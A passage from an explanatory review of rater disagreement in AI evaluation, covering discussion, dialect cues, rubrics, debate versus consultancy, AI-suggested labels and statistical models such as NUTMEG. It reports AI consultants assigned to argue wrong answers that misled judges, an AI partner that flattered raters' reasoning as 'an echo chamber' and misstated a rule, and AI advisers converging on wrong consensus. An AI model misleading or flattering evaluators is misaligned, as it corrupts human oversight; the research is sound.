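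Both tasks have a right answer, and a rater who knows it can usually show why it is right. *Cicero* shows that discussion can correct mistakes, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare groups of raters, so it doesn't show whether discussion can correct mistakes that vary with raters' politics or background. It might do so when one group lacks information that the other can supply. If the groups want the rule to do different things, neither may be able to show the other that its answer is right.

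Each discussion took 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and answering a counterargument. Discussion also reduces the benefit of averaging a panel's ratings, because people who have talked to each other no longer make independent errors. Suppose 24 raters discuss an item in eight groups of three, and the remaining noise of any two members of the same group correlates at 0.5. Averaging their ratings then removes only as much noise as averaging 12 independent raters with the same individual noise. Discussion can still be worthwhile if it makes each rater much more accurate.

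Workers in *Cicero* also moved from partner to partner, and some openly reused an argument from an earlier discussion. This could spread both good arguments and persuasive bad ones through the pool, just as shared links can expose all raters to the same misleading page.

### An AI discussion partner

Discussion between people requires several of them to be online at once. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the human partner with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They told it to behave like Socrates, questioning a rater's reasons without bringing in outside knowledge. Each of 133 Americans labeled one review and one sentence from Schaekermann and colleagues' collection, discussed both with the model, and could then change their labels.

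On the relation task, participants changed 24% of their labels, compared with 8% in Schaekermann and colleagues' data. Accuracy on sentences with a known answer rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. On sarcasm, participants changed 6%, compared with 11% in the older data, a difference that wasn't significant.

The gain in accuracy, eight more correct labels out of 71, is hard to interpret because it came entirely from sentences where the correct label was "not expressed". Participants initially saw relations that weren't there, so anything that pushed them towards "not expressed" would have improved their score. The AI model sometimes pushed them that way with the incorrect claim that a sentence had to state the relation outright, but according to Khadar and colleagues, it corrected misunderstandings in most conversations where the rules came up.

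The study also had no randomly assigned control group and instead used a comparison group of workers whom another team had recruited seven years earlier on a different platform. Khadar and colleagues calculated that accuracy in that older study rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%, which seems to contradict the significant improvement that Schaekermann and colleagues reported. But the two analyses used different subsets of the data. The original analysis excluded the extra discussions of the most ambiguous texts and the labels that workers had changed to "irresolvable". Discussion may have helped much less on the hardest cases.

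Across both tasks, participants were "very sure" of 58% of their labels before talking to the AI model and 85% afterwards, although more than a third of the relation labels that could be checked were still wrong. The AI model, which one participant called "an echo chamber", tended to summarize and approve their reasoning, and this probably explains some of the added confidence.

Khadar and colleagues recorded participants' sex and ethnicity but did not compare labels across those groups. An AI partner could reduce differences between groups by raising objections that a rater would never hear from their own circle. It could also create a new shared error if thousands of raters talk to the same model and it gets the rule wrong in the same way each time.

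The closest evidence on opposed views concerns political opinions rather than ratings. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments, with 5,000 people in total, on using an AI model to prompt people to spell out the arguments for their position. The prompting made extreme positions on one gun policy more moderate than reflective writing or help with grammar did. That should usually narrow the gap between opposed groups, at least on that policy, but it doesn't imply that either group would rate an item more accurately.

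### Telling raters who wrote a tweet

General discussion may not address the reason for a group's offset. When researchers already suspect a reason, they can give raters specific information that should correct the offset. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with tweets in African American English.

They first found that, in a dataset of 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in this dialect correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of White users.

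In the experiment, crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat that as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Tweet only | Dialect | Race |
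|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were significant except the effect of dialect on personal offense. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer about offending anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. The average for personal offense fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers considered the author's race.

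*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical (2026)* takes this as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the tweets. That seems right, because the tweets were the same in every condition. The experiment is some of the clearest evidence that information can change the systematic part of a rating. Hiring more workers from the same pool would have made the estimate of 0.55 more precise without lowering it to 0.44.

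It is less clear that 0.44 is closer to the target, because the study had no independent measure of which tweets were harmless. The only earlier labels were the ones suspected of bias. Some raters may have learned that a phrase is friendly in the dialect. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. That motive would lower the ratings of abusive tweets as well as harmless ones.

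Both kinds of information changed raters' answers about whether a tweet could offend anyone, which is partly a question of how people use words. Naming the dialect alone did not significantly change whether raters said the tweet offended them, which is a personal reaction. This fits the idea that information corrects ignorance more easily than it changes feelings, but it doesn't rule out that raters wanted to look unprejudiced.

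The experiment varied what raters knew about the author's group, but it did not compare groups of raters. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and the published results combine all of them. The information may have moved White raters' ratings closer to Black raters', or it may have lowered both groups' ratings by the same amount and left the gap unchanged. Sap and colleagues' later work on raters' attitudes found that conservatives rated such posts as more offensive, but it did not test whether telling them the dialect would help.

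### Reminding raters of their own bias

A developer can also give raters information about themselves. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked crowd workers whether statements were biased and compared each worker's labels with that worker's opinions on the topic. They therefore measured systematic disagreement, although they grouped people by opinion and not by demographic identity.

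In 2019 the same three researchers tested ways to reduce bias, including reminding workers about their own. They reported that workers with strong opinions tended to give biased labels, as did experienced workers, and that the bias could be reduced.

A reminder adds no facts about the item, so it can only help raters who have some idea how they would answer if they set their opinion aside. For example, a rater may know that "disastrous" is a loaded word but let it pass because they agree with it. A rater who thinks "disastrous" is a plain description would see nothing to correct. Reminders could also make careful raters overcorrect and label fair statements about their own side as biased.

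Reminding raters to suppress their opinions suits tasks where they are supposed to set personal views aside. If the developer wants to know what people think, the reminder would distort the answers.

### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

The instructions therefore have to make clear whether the developer wants descriptive or prescriptive judgments, in Röttger and colleagues' sense. For the same post, a descriptive question might be "Do you find this hateful?" and a prescriptive one might be "Does this meet the definition of hate speech in our guidelines?"

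Röttger and colleagues had three groups of raters label the same tweets. One group gave their own views, one applied detailed guidelines, and one applied only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement was far higher with the detailed guidelines than in either other group. Telling raters to apply a rule did little to raise agreement when the rule was so short that they had to fill in most of it themselves.

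This was also a measure of overall agreement, so it doesn't show whether the guidelines narrowed any gap between identity groups.

### Can experts agree on political neutrality?

The fullest form of prescriptive instruction is a detailed rubric, which breaks a judgment into explicit rules and steps. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one for deciding whether an AI model's answer about the news is politically neutral. Forum AI, the organization behind it, uses such rubrics to build automated judges.

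Senior experts designed the rubric as a flowchart. The rater first classifies the user's request, for example as a factual question, a question with a false premise, or a request to argue for one side, and then applies the rules for that type. If the user asks for an argument for one side, providing it counts as neutral and refusing does not. If the question has a false premise, the answer must correct the premise without overcorrecting. Each rule comes with examples of answers that pass and fail.

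Two experts independently applied the rubric to about 160 answers that the team had held back for testing. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral (95% interval 0.60 to 0.83) and 0.65 on the direction of any political lean, just below the team's target of 0.67.

These figures are much higher than the alphas of 0.1 to 0.3 that are common in datasets of safety and offensiveness ratings. But the tasks and raters were very different, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap. Goldfarb and colleagues didn't report how well the same experts agreed without the rubric. They also used only one pair of experts and didn't compare ratings by ideology, so we can't tell from these figures whether liberals and conservatives would apply the rubric the same way.

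When experts agreed too little while the team was developing its rubrics, senior experts looked at where they differed and revised the rules. If a disagreement seemed to reflect "reasonable pluralism", a larger group discussed it and, if necessary, decided by majority vote. This is a sensible way to produce usable labels, but because the rules were designed partly to increase agreement, high agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

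### Whose answer is in the rule?

A rubric can close the gap between two groups completely without making anyone more accurate. Take the article that conservatives rated 3 and liberals rated 5 for how misleading it was, and suppose they disagree only about whether leaving out the other side's reply is misleading. Both groups would give the article a 5 if they followed a rubric that required at least a 5 for such an omission, or a 3 if they followed one that didn't count an omission alone as misleading.

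Raters agree perfectly under either rubric. The first contains the liberals' answer and the second contains the conservatives', so this agreement can't help a developer choose between the rubrics.

Real rubrics contain choices like this. Goldfarb and colleagues' rules on sources flag outlets that a state controls, such as RT, but not publicly funded ones with editorial independence, such as the BBC and NPR. An expert who doubts NPR's independence still has to leave it unflagged, so the rule could settle that political disagreement in advance. The rubric's neutrality rules penalize answers that treat weak evidence as equal to strong evidence, which leaves more to the rater. Liberals and conservatives may well disagree about which evidence is strong, so their ratings could still differ.

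Goldfarb and colleagues chose experts with varied professional and political backgrounds to try to prevent one side from writing the rules. They acknowledge that their standards are not the only reasonable ones, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. When raters apply a platform's policy, somebody has to decide what the policy is, and users can criticize a written rule more easily than thousands of separate labels. For a question of fact, a rubric reduces error only if it directs raters to better evidence or reasoning. A rule that dictates the wrong answer would lead raters to make the same error. If the developer wants to know what a population thinks, the rubric replaces that population's views with the views of whoever wrote it.

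Researchers could test whether a rubric removes systematic disagreement or just moves it from the raters to the people who write the rubric. They could ask a panel of liberals and a panel of conservatives to write separate rubrics for the same task, then randomly assign raters from both parties to use one of the rubrics or neither. If a gap between the parties remained under a rubric, raters would still be relying on their own views where the rubric was unclear, or refusing to follow it. If the gap closed under both rubrics but the two produced different labels, the disagreement would have moved to the panels. If the gap closed and the labels matched, the original difference probably came from unclear instructions, which either panel could have fixed.

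## Experiments in which an AI system supplies the arguments or the evidence

Written rules and discussion help only if someone involved knows enough to judge the item. Ordinary raters may not know enough to judge an AI model's answer about surgery or contract law, so a developer can have an AI system argue for or against the answer, look up sources or suggest a label. This help is cheap and covers almost any subject. But if the same AI system advises every rater, its mistakes can mislead all of them, whatever their politics or background.

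### Debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models in place of human judges.

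Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, reasoning that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But debate works only if the judge accepts sound refutations. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 article by Irving and Amanda Askell for the warning that human biases make it uncertain whether truthful arguments would win in practice. If conservatives dismiss sound arguments for liberal-sounding conclusions, and liberals dismiss sound arguments for conservative-sounding ones, debate would leave the systematic disagreement between them in place.

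Some early successes with debate came on questions about which judges were unlikely to have strong beliefs. For example, judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading-comprehension questions about stories they hadn't read.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong beliefs. They picked 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

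Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence level, then answered again after three rounds of argument in which the judge could ask questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. Each protocol had 448sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
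|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and the gap between them stayed at about two points. Consultancy moved mainstream judges from four points ahead of the skeptics to eight points behind.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalize performance across belief groups. But the groups were almost equally accurate before the debates began, so debate had little gap to close. Broad beliefs about the pandemic seem to have helped little in judging such specific claims. A better test would use claims on which one group starts out much less accurate.

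It is also uncertain whether the two protocols affected the groups differently. A statistical model that allowed for repeated sessions by the same judge estimated how much more debate helped mainstream judges than skeptics, compared with consultancy. The odds ratio was 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the true difference could be large or nonexistent.

The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues found a smaller advantage for debate over consultancy on these claims, about 4 points compared with 10 on the COVID-19 claims.

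### How one-sided arguments misled people

Mainstream judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions in both debate and consultancy. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. So the advantage of debate for these judges was that they abandoned right answers less often. Skeptical judges' changes of mind did not differ significantly between the protocols.

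Consultancy may have hurt only mainstream judges because they followed the consultant more often. Their final answers agreed with the consultant's in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for skeptics. Since the consultant was right only about half the time, following it more often pulled accuracy down towards 50%. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept their answer in 40% of sessions and skeptics in 61%. People who trust scientific authorities may also find it harder to resist an adviser that cites papers, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

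Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant frequently triggered resistance, but judges who disagreed with it still switched to its side about 60% of the time. They switched in 75% of cases when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell whether it was right.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

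### Equal accuracy is not agreement

Two groups can be almost equally accurate and still disagree often. After debate, mainstream judges were wrong 29% of the time and skeptics 31%. Each claim was either true or false, so a mainstream judge and a skeptic would disagree only when exactly one of them was wrong. That would happen on 2% of claims if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on 60% if their mistakes never did.

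If one judge's mistakes were unrelated to the other's, the disagreement rate would be 47% before debate and 42% after. Higher accuracy alone would produce a fall of that size, even if the two groups had become no more similar in which claims they tended to get wrong.

Skeptics and mainstream judges could both be 70% accurate and still have large offsets in opposite directions, if skeptics wrongly rejected claims in favor of vaccines while mainstream judges wrongly accepted some. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can calculate how often the two groups gave the same answer to the same claim. The estimate would be rough, because each group judged each claim in fewer than two debates on average.

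### Checking an answer from an AI model

Outside experiments, a rater rarely hears two equally matched advocates. More often an AI model has given an answer and the rater must decide whether to believe it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For every question, participants did the following:

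1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read an answer written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and revised their probabilities.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). About half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

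After doing their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of questions and 73% with it. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without doing any research would have scored 75%.

Some participants wrote in their notes that they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and treated this as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

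Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer if a contradiction would have been hard to find. Suppose a short search finds nothing against an answer 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so finding nothing should raise a person's confidence in the answer from 75% to only 78%. Recchia and colleagues attribute the participants' growing confidence to confirmation bias, but a small increase could be reasonable even when the answer is wrong, because an unbiased person would also become slightly more confident if a search that is bad at finding mistakes found none.

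The list of checking questions didn't make the searches much better. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the lists' suggestions would probably lead a layperson towards the right answer. Participants who had the lists trusted GPT-4's correct answers less than participants without them did, but trusted its wrong answers just as much.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but the standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. This difference would be expected if GPT-4's answers had led people in the main groups to get the same questions right and wrong, although the group without AI answers was very small and recruited separately.

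### Fewer disagreements, more shared mistakes

An example shows how deference affects a panel. Suppose raters answer true-or-false questions, and on their own each is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. They then see an AI model's answer to each question. Each rater cannot tell when the model is wrong, follows it on 70% of the questions, and answers the rest alone.

| | One rater correct | Majority of 25 raters correct | Two raters disagree |
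|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 60% | 85% | 48% |
| AI right 50% of the time | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 71% | 75% | 23% |
| AI right 95% of the time | 85% | 95% | 22% |

With an AI model that is right 75% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate but the panel becomes less accurate. Without the model, raters who are right can outvote those who make mistakes. With it, most raters make the same mistake whenever the model does, so adding more raters doesn't help.

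Disagreement among evaluators falls by about half whether the AI assistant is right 50% or 95% of the time, so a developer could not tell from higher agreement alone whether the assistant is useful.

Deference to the AI model also narrows gaps between groups. If 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would answer "true" on their own, and both groups follow the AI model on 70% of questions, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. The groups still differ on the questions they answer themselves, and comparing their answers cannot reveal a mistake that both took from the AI model.

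Recchia and colleagues did not compare groups with different beliefs, so their experiment doesn't measure this narrowing. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-4, so raters who defer to them would usually be right more often, as in the last row of the table, but the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to notice.

### Why people and AI can do well together without real checking

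A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed more encouraging. People who talked through difficult questions with an AI model did better than people or the model did alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse results on a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew themselves and relied on the model for the rest.

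This strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, even if nobody checks the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. An AI model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the others, they score 72%. But they also copy all the model's mistakes on those other questions, and their advantage over the model alone disappears as the model comes to answer correctly every question the person knows.

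Harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which could also explain the pattern in the transcripts. The pattern was absent from the study's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence that people were evaluating the AI's claims, but it doesn't show that they never did.

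Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Those who read the arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The two groups didn't differ significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general.

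### Suggested labels

Developers often show raters a label to confirm or correct, without any arguments for it. A rater can agree every time and finish the task without checking any of the labels.

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had made up these suggestions so they could control the errors. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. So the suggestions were most likely to lead people to the same mistake where the task needed judgment.

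Raters who liked AI missed more of the errors in the AI's labels, while skeptics changed more labels that were already right. This systematic difference between the groups exists only because there is an AI label to trust or distrust. If trust in AI differed by party, a suggested label could create a partisan gap on a task unrelated to politics.

The skeptics' advantage in overall accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Four of the seven labels that counted towards the results contained errors. If the AI system were nearly always right, overcorrection would matter more and the skeptics might do worse.

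More than half the participants hadn't taken the survey about AI. They were typical of the crowd workers a developer would recruit, and their results resembled those of people with favorable attitudes toward AI. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Whether the AI system's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, so early mistakes did not make people more careful later.

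Requiring raters to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion reduced the number of corrections. Raters left more errors uncorrected but also changed fewer correct labels, and the regression analysis showed no overall effect on accuracy.

The influence of AI suggestions is harder to detect when a task has no single right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI-suggested labels on subjective tasks with 410 raters and more than 7,000 ratings. The suggestions didn't make raters faster but did make them more confident. Raters adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

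Suppose 60% of a population would call a joke harmless and 40% would call it offensive. If an AI model suggests "harmless" and half of the 40% go along with it, 80% of the ratings will be "harmless". If the ratings are meant to measure what people think, the suggestion has made them less accurate while making raters agree more. An expert could not detect this error by examining the joke, because the error is about how many people find it offensive.

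Schroeder and colleagues also found that AI models appeared to perform better when the researchers scored them against labels that people had produced with AI help. The test was partly circular, because models scored well for matching opinions that the labelers had taken from an AI model.

### Sources without a verdict

A developer can avoid suggesting an answer by having the AI system find evidence and leaving the conclusion to the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of help for people fact-checking AI outputs. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and label. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

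In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, people could search the internet and still became more confident in wrong answers. The important difference is probably that they had already seen GPT-4's verdict, so they searched with an answer in mind and could count anything compatible with it as support. People who see only the evidence have to form a view before they can defer to anyone. The two studies also used different tasks, so the order of evidence and verdict may not explain the whole difference in results.

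An AI system that gives no verdict still influences raters by choosing their sources. If every rater gets the same pages, they may make the same mistakes, as with the shared links in the news experiment by Resnick and colleagues. A slanted selection may also be harder to spot than a wrong label, since every page in it could be accurate.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI ratings with human ratings, based on how confident the AI rater was, worked better than relying on either alone. Human ratings add little to the combination if the raters have already copied the AI. In principle, this method could keep their judgments independent, since a developer can combine the ratings afterwards without showing raters the AI's.

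### When the AI advisers agree with each other

In a debate, the judge always knows that the answer is in dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the AI advisers try to settle their dispute instead. Two models that had given different answers looked for the premise or step on which they differed. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI model then judged the result, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

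The questions were hard multiple-choice problems on which exactly one adviser had started with the right answer. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate. The method's advantage disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate in a follow-up test.

Two of the paper's comparisons make the result less impressive. When the advisers argued separately, without responding to each other, the judges averaged 57.0%, which is better than with debate. The better adviser in each pair had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always picked that adviser's original answer would also have beaten the new method.

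The judge contributed very little, because the advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions and one of the judges accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which the adviser that had been right changed its answer and both agreed on the wrong one.

An agreement trap hides the dispute that would have given the judge reason to be careful, as discussion among human raters sometimes did. But a pair of AI models could present the same wrong consensus to thousands of raters, whereas a human group's mistake usually stays within that group.

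### Comparing the forms of help

These experiments used different questions, people and AI models, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank the forms of help. The forms do differ in what they require of a rater and in what can mislead a whole panel.

| Form of help | What a rater must do to catch an AI mistake | What can mislead all raters at once |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested label | Redo the task | The label |
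| One-sided argument | Think of the missing objections or find them | The argument and its conclusion |
| Two-sided argument | Work out which side is right | A false argument that is more persuasive than the true one |
| Sources without a verdict | Read the sources and draw a conclusion | The choice of sources |

A two-sided argument gives the rater the objections that a one-sided argument leaves out, which probably explains why mainstream judges kept so many of their correct answers in debate. It also gives each group reasons against its own position, which people may never look for when they search on their own. But raters still have to weigh those reasons, and even a debate that states both positions perfectly could leave a disagreement that comes from values.

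Sources without a verdict are less useful to raters who can't understand them, which was part of the difficulty with the questions on law and surgery. Such raters may need an argument that explains why a source matters.

A suggested label can produce the most agreement, because it gives all raters the same answer and they can accept it with the least thought. It can hide a disagreement about values as easily as it can correct a factual mistake, so a small gap between groups is least informative when raters have seen a label first.

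One precaution is to collect raters' judgments before showing them the AI system's help. Rahman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues both did this, which let them see who changed their minds and in which direction. A developer who keeps the first ratings can see where the groups originally disagreed and check those items separately, even if everyone agrees after seeing the help. Answering first may make some people reluctant to change their minds, so it is worth also showing the help to other raters who haven't answered yet.

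## Models and simulations: separating group differences from noise after the ratings are in

Once the ratings are in, a developer can no longer show raters a missing document or let them talk to each other. The developer can still use statistical models to estimate which ratings are accidental errors and which reflect a group's view, and can use weights to change how much each group counts. Neither method can show whether a group would have answered differently if it had known more.

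### One correct answer per group

Many methods for cleaning up ratings build on a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and estimates the labels and the raters' reliability together. Raters who often match the estimated labels get more weight, which changes the labels, and this repeats until the estimates settle. If a minority group sees some items differently from everyone else, the model treats the group's members as unreliable.

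Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed the assumption of one true label. Their model, also called NUTMEG, gives each item a separate correct label for each group. It assumes that ratings arise like this:

1. Each group has one correct label for the item. Before the model sees any ratings, every label is equally likely.
2. Each rater has a fixed probability of answering properly on any item, which is the rater's competence.
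3. A rater who answers properly always gives their own group's label.
4. Otherwise, the rater picks a label at random, with personal habits such as usually clicking "safe".

The software then infers from the ratings which competences, habits and group labels best explain them. Suppose a conservative with a competence of 0.9, who picks either label equally often when not answering properly, calls a comment offensive. The chance of that rating is 0.95 if the conservative label is "offensive" and 0.05 if it isn't, so the model puts the probability that conservatives find the comment offensive at 95%. With a competence of 0.4, it would be 70%. If a second conservative with a competence of 0.5 calls the comment inoffensive, the probability falls from 95% to 86%.

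This calculation excludes liberals' ratings of the comment, so liberals can't outvote the conservative view. But one careless conservative can make the two groups appear to differ when they don't.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. The data had 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often raters answered at random (up to 25% of the time on average). Majority voting and four older models recovered the majority's labels well, but they got more of the minority's labels wrong as true disagreement increased. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older model.

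NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups nearly always agreed, as the example of the careless conservative suggests. It also underestimated disagreement when the groups nearly always differed.

Small groups were the main difficulty. If 20% of raters belong to the minority, five random raters will include none of them on about a third of items. NUTMEG fills these gaps using the minority's answers to other items on which the majority gave the same label. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, NUTMEG got 92% of the minority's labels right with five ratings per item. When the minority made up 10%, accuracy was below 92% even with 15 ratings per item. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than buying more ratings from everyone.

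These tests favor NUTMEG, because the simulated raters behaved almost exactly as the model assumes. Results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained language models on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings to predict how each demographic group would rate a text, then tested them on raters who weren't in the training data. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on the raw ratings, majority votes or MACE's labels. For offensiveness, the choice of training labels made no significant difference.

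Ivey and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that the groups didn't differ systematically on offensiveness. But Pei and Jurgens found a larger gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness than on politeness in the same dataset. Reducing the five-point ratings to two labels may have made the gap harder to detect. Large differences within groups may also have obscured it, since NUTMEG can't represent them. It treats a conservative who sincerely disagrees with most conservatives as a rater who often answers at random.

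### How far to trust a small group's average

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 works on rater disagreement and concluded that the most successful models use partial pooling. These models pull the estimate for each rater or group towards the overall pattern, more strongly when there is less data, rather than treating all raters as identical or estimating each rater or group separately.

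In a simple version, the estimated gap between a group and the overall average is

estimated gap = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the typical size of real gaps, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of raters from the group. Say τ is 0.4 points and σ is 1.5. If five raters from a group average one point above everyone else, the estimated gap is only 0.26 points. With 50 raters it is 0.78.

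This prevents a couple of careless raters from creating what looks like a group view. But when a small group really does differ from everyone else by a point, the model understates the gap until more members of the group have rated the item.

### Does the task have one answer?

Chew and colleagues use their framework to ask whether a task behaves as if it has a single correct answer. They allow each person to have a stable reading of an item that differs from the shared one. A person can then disagree with everyone else without making an error, but can also mistakenly give an answer that doesn't match their own reading.

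Telling these apart takes more than one rating per person. The researchers used VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged 500 pairs of sentences. They labeled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained why in writing. Two months later, they judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, without being told whose they were.

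The source of the errors depended on how an error was defined. When it meant departing from the consensus, differences between items mattered more than differences between people. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this comparison is somewhat circular because the researchers partly used the ratings themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, error rates varied little between items but a lot between people. The estimates imply that a typical person rejected about 7% of their own answers, while someone one standard deviation higher rejected 21% and someone one standard deviation lower rejected 2%. People were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items. They seem to have had a reading that made sense to them, even where others disagreed.

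The third analysis looked at who accepted whose explanations.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the person judging was | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Particular pairs of people agreeing more or less than expected | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual readings describe this task better than a single shared truth. The evidence in the table is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Strictness is a general habit, like a teacher's harsh marking, so it doesn't show that someone reads particular sentences differently. Agreement between particular pairs is better evidence of shared perspectives, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variation. Four people are too few to show how much people in general differ, and the analysis didn't compare groups.

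The method still helps developers choose a remedy. If most disagreement comes from confusing items, they should rewrite the items or the instructions. If it comes from stable differences between people, they should keep the ratings separate and find out more about the raters.

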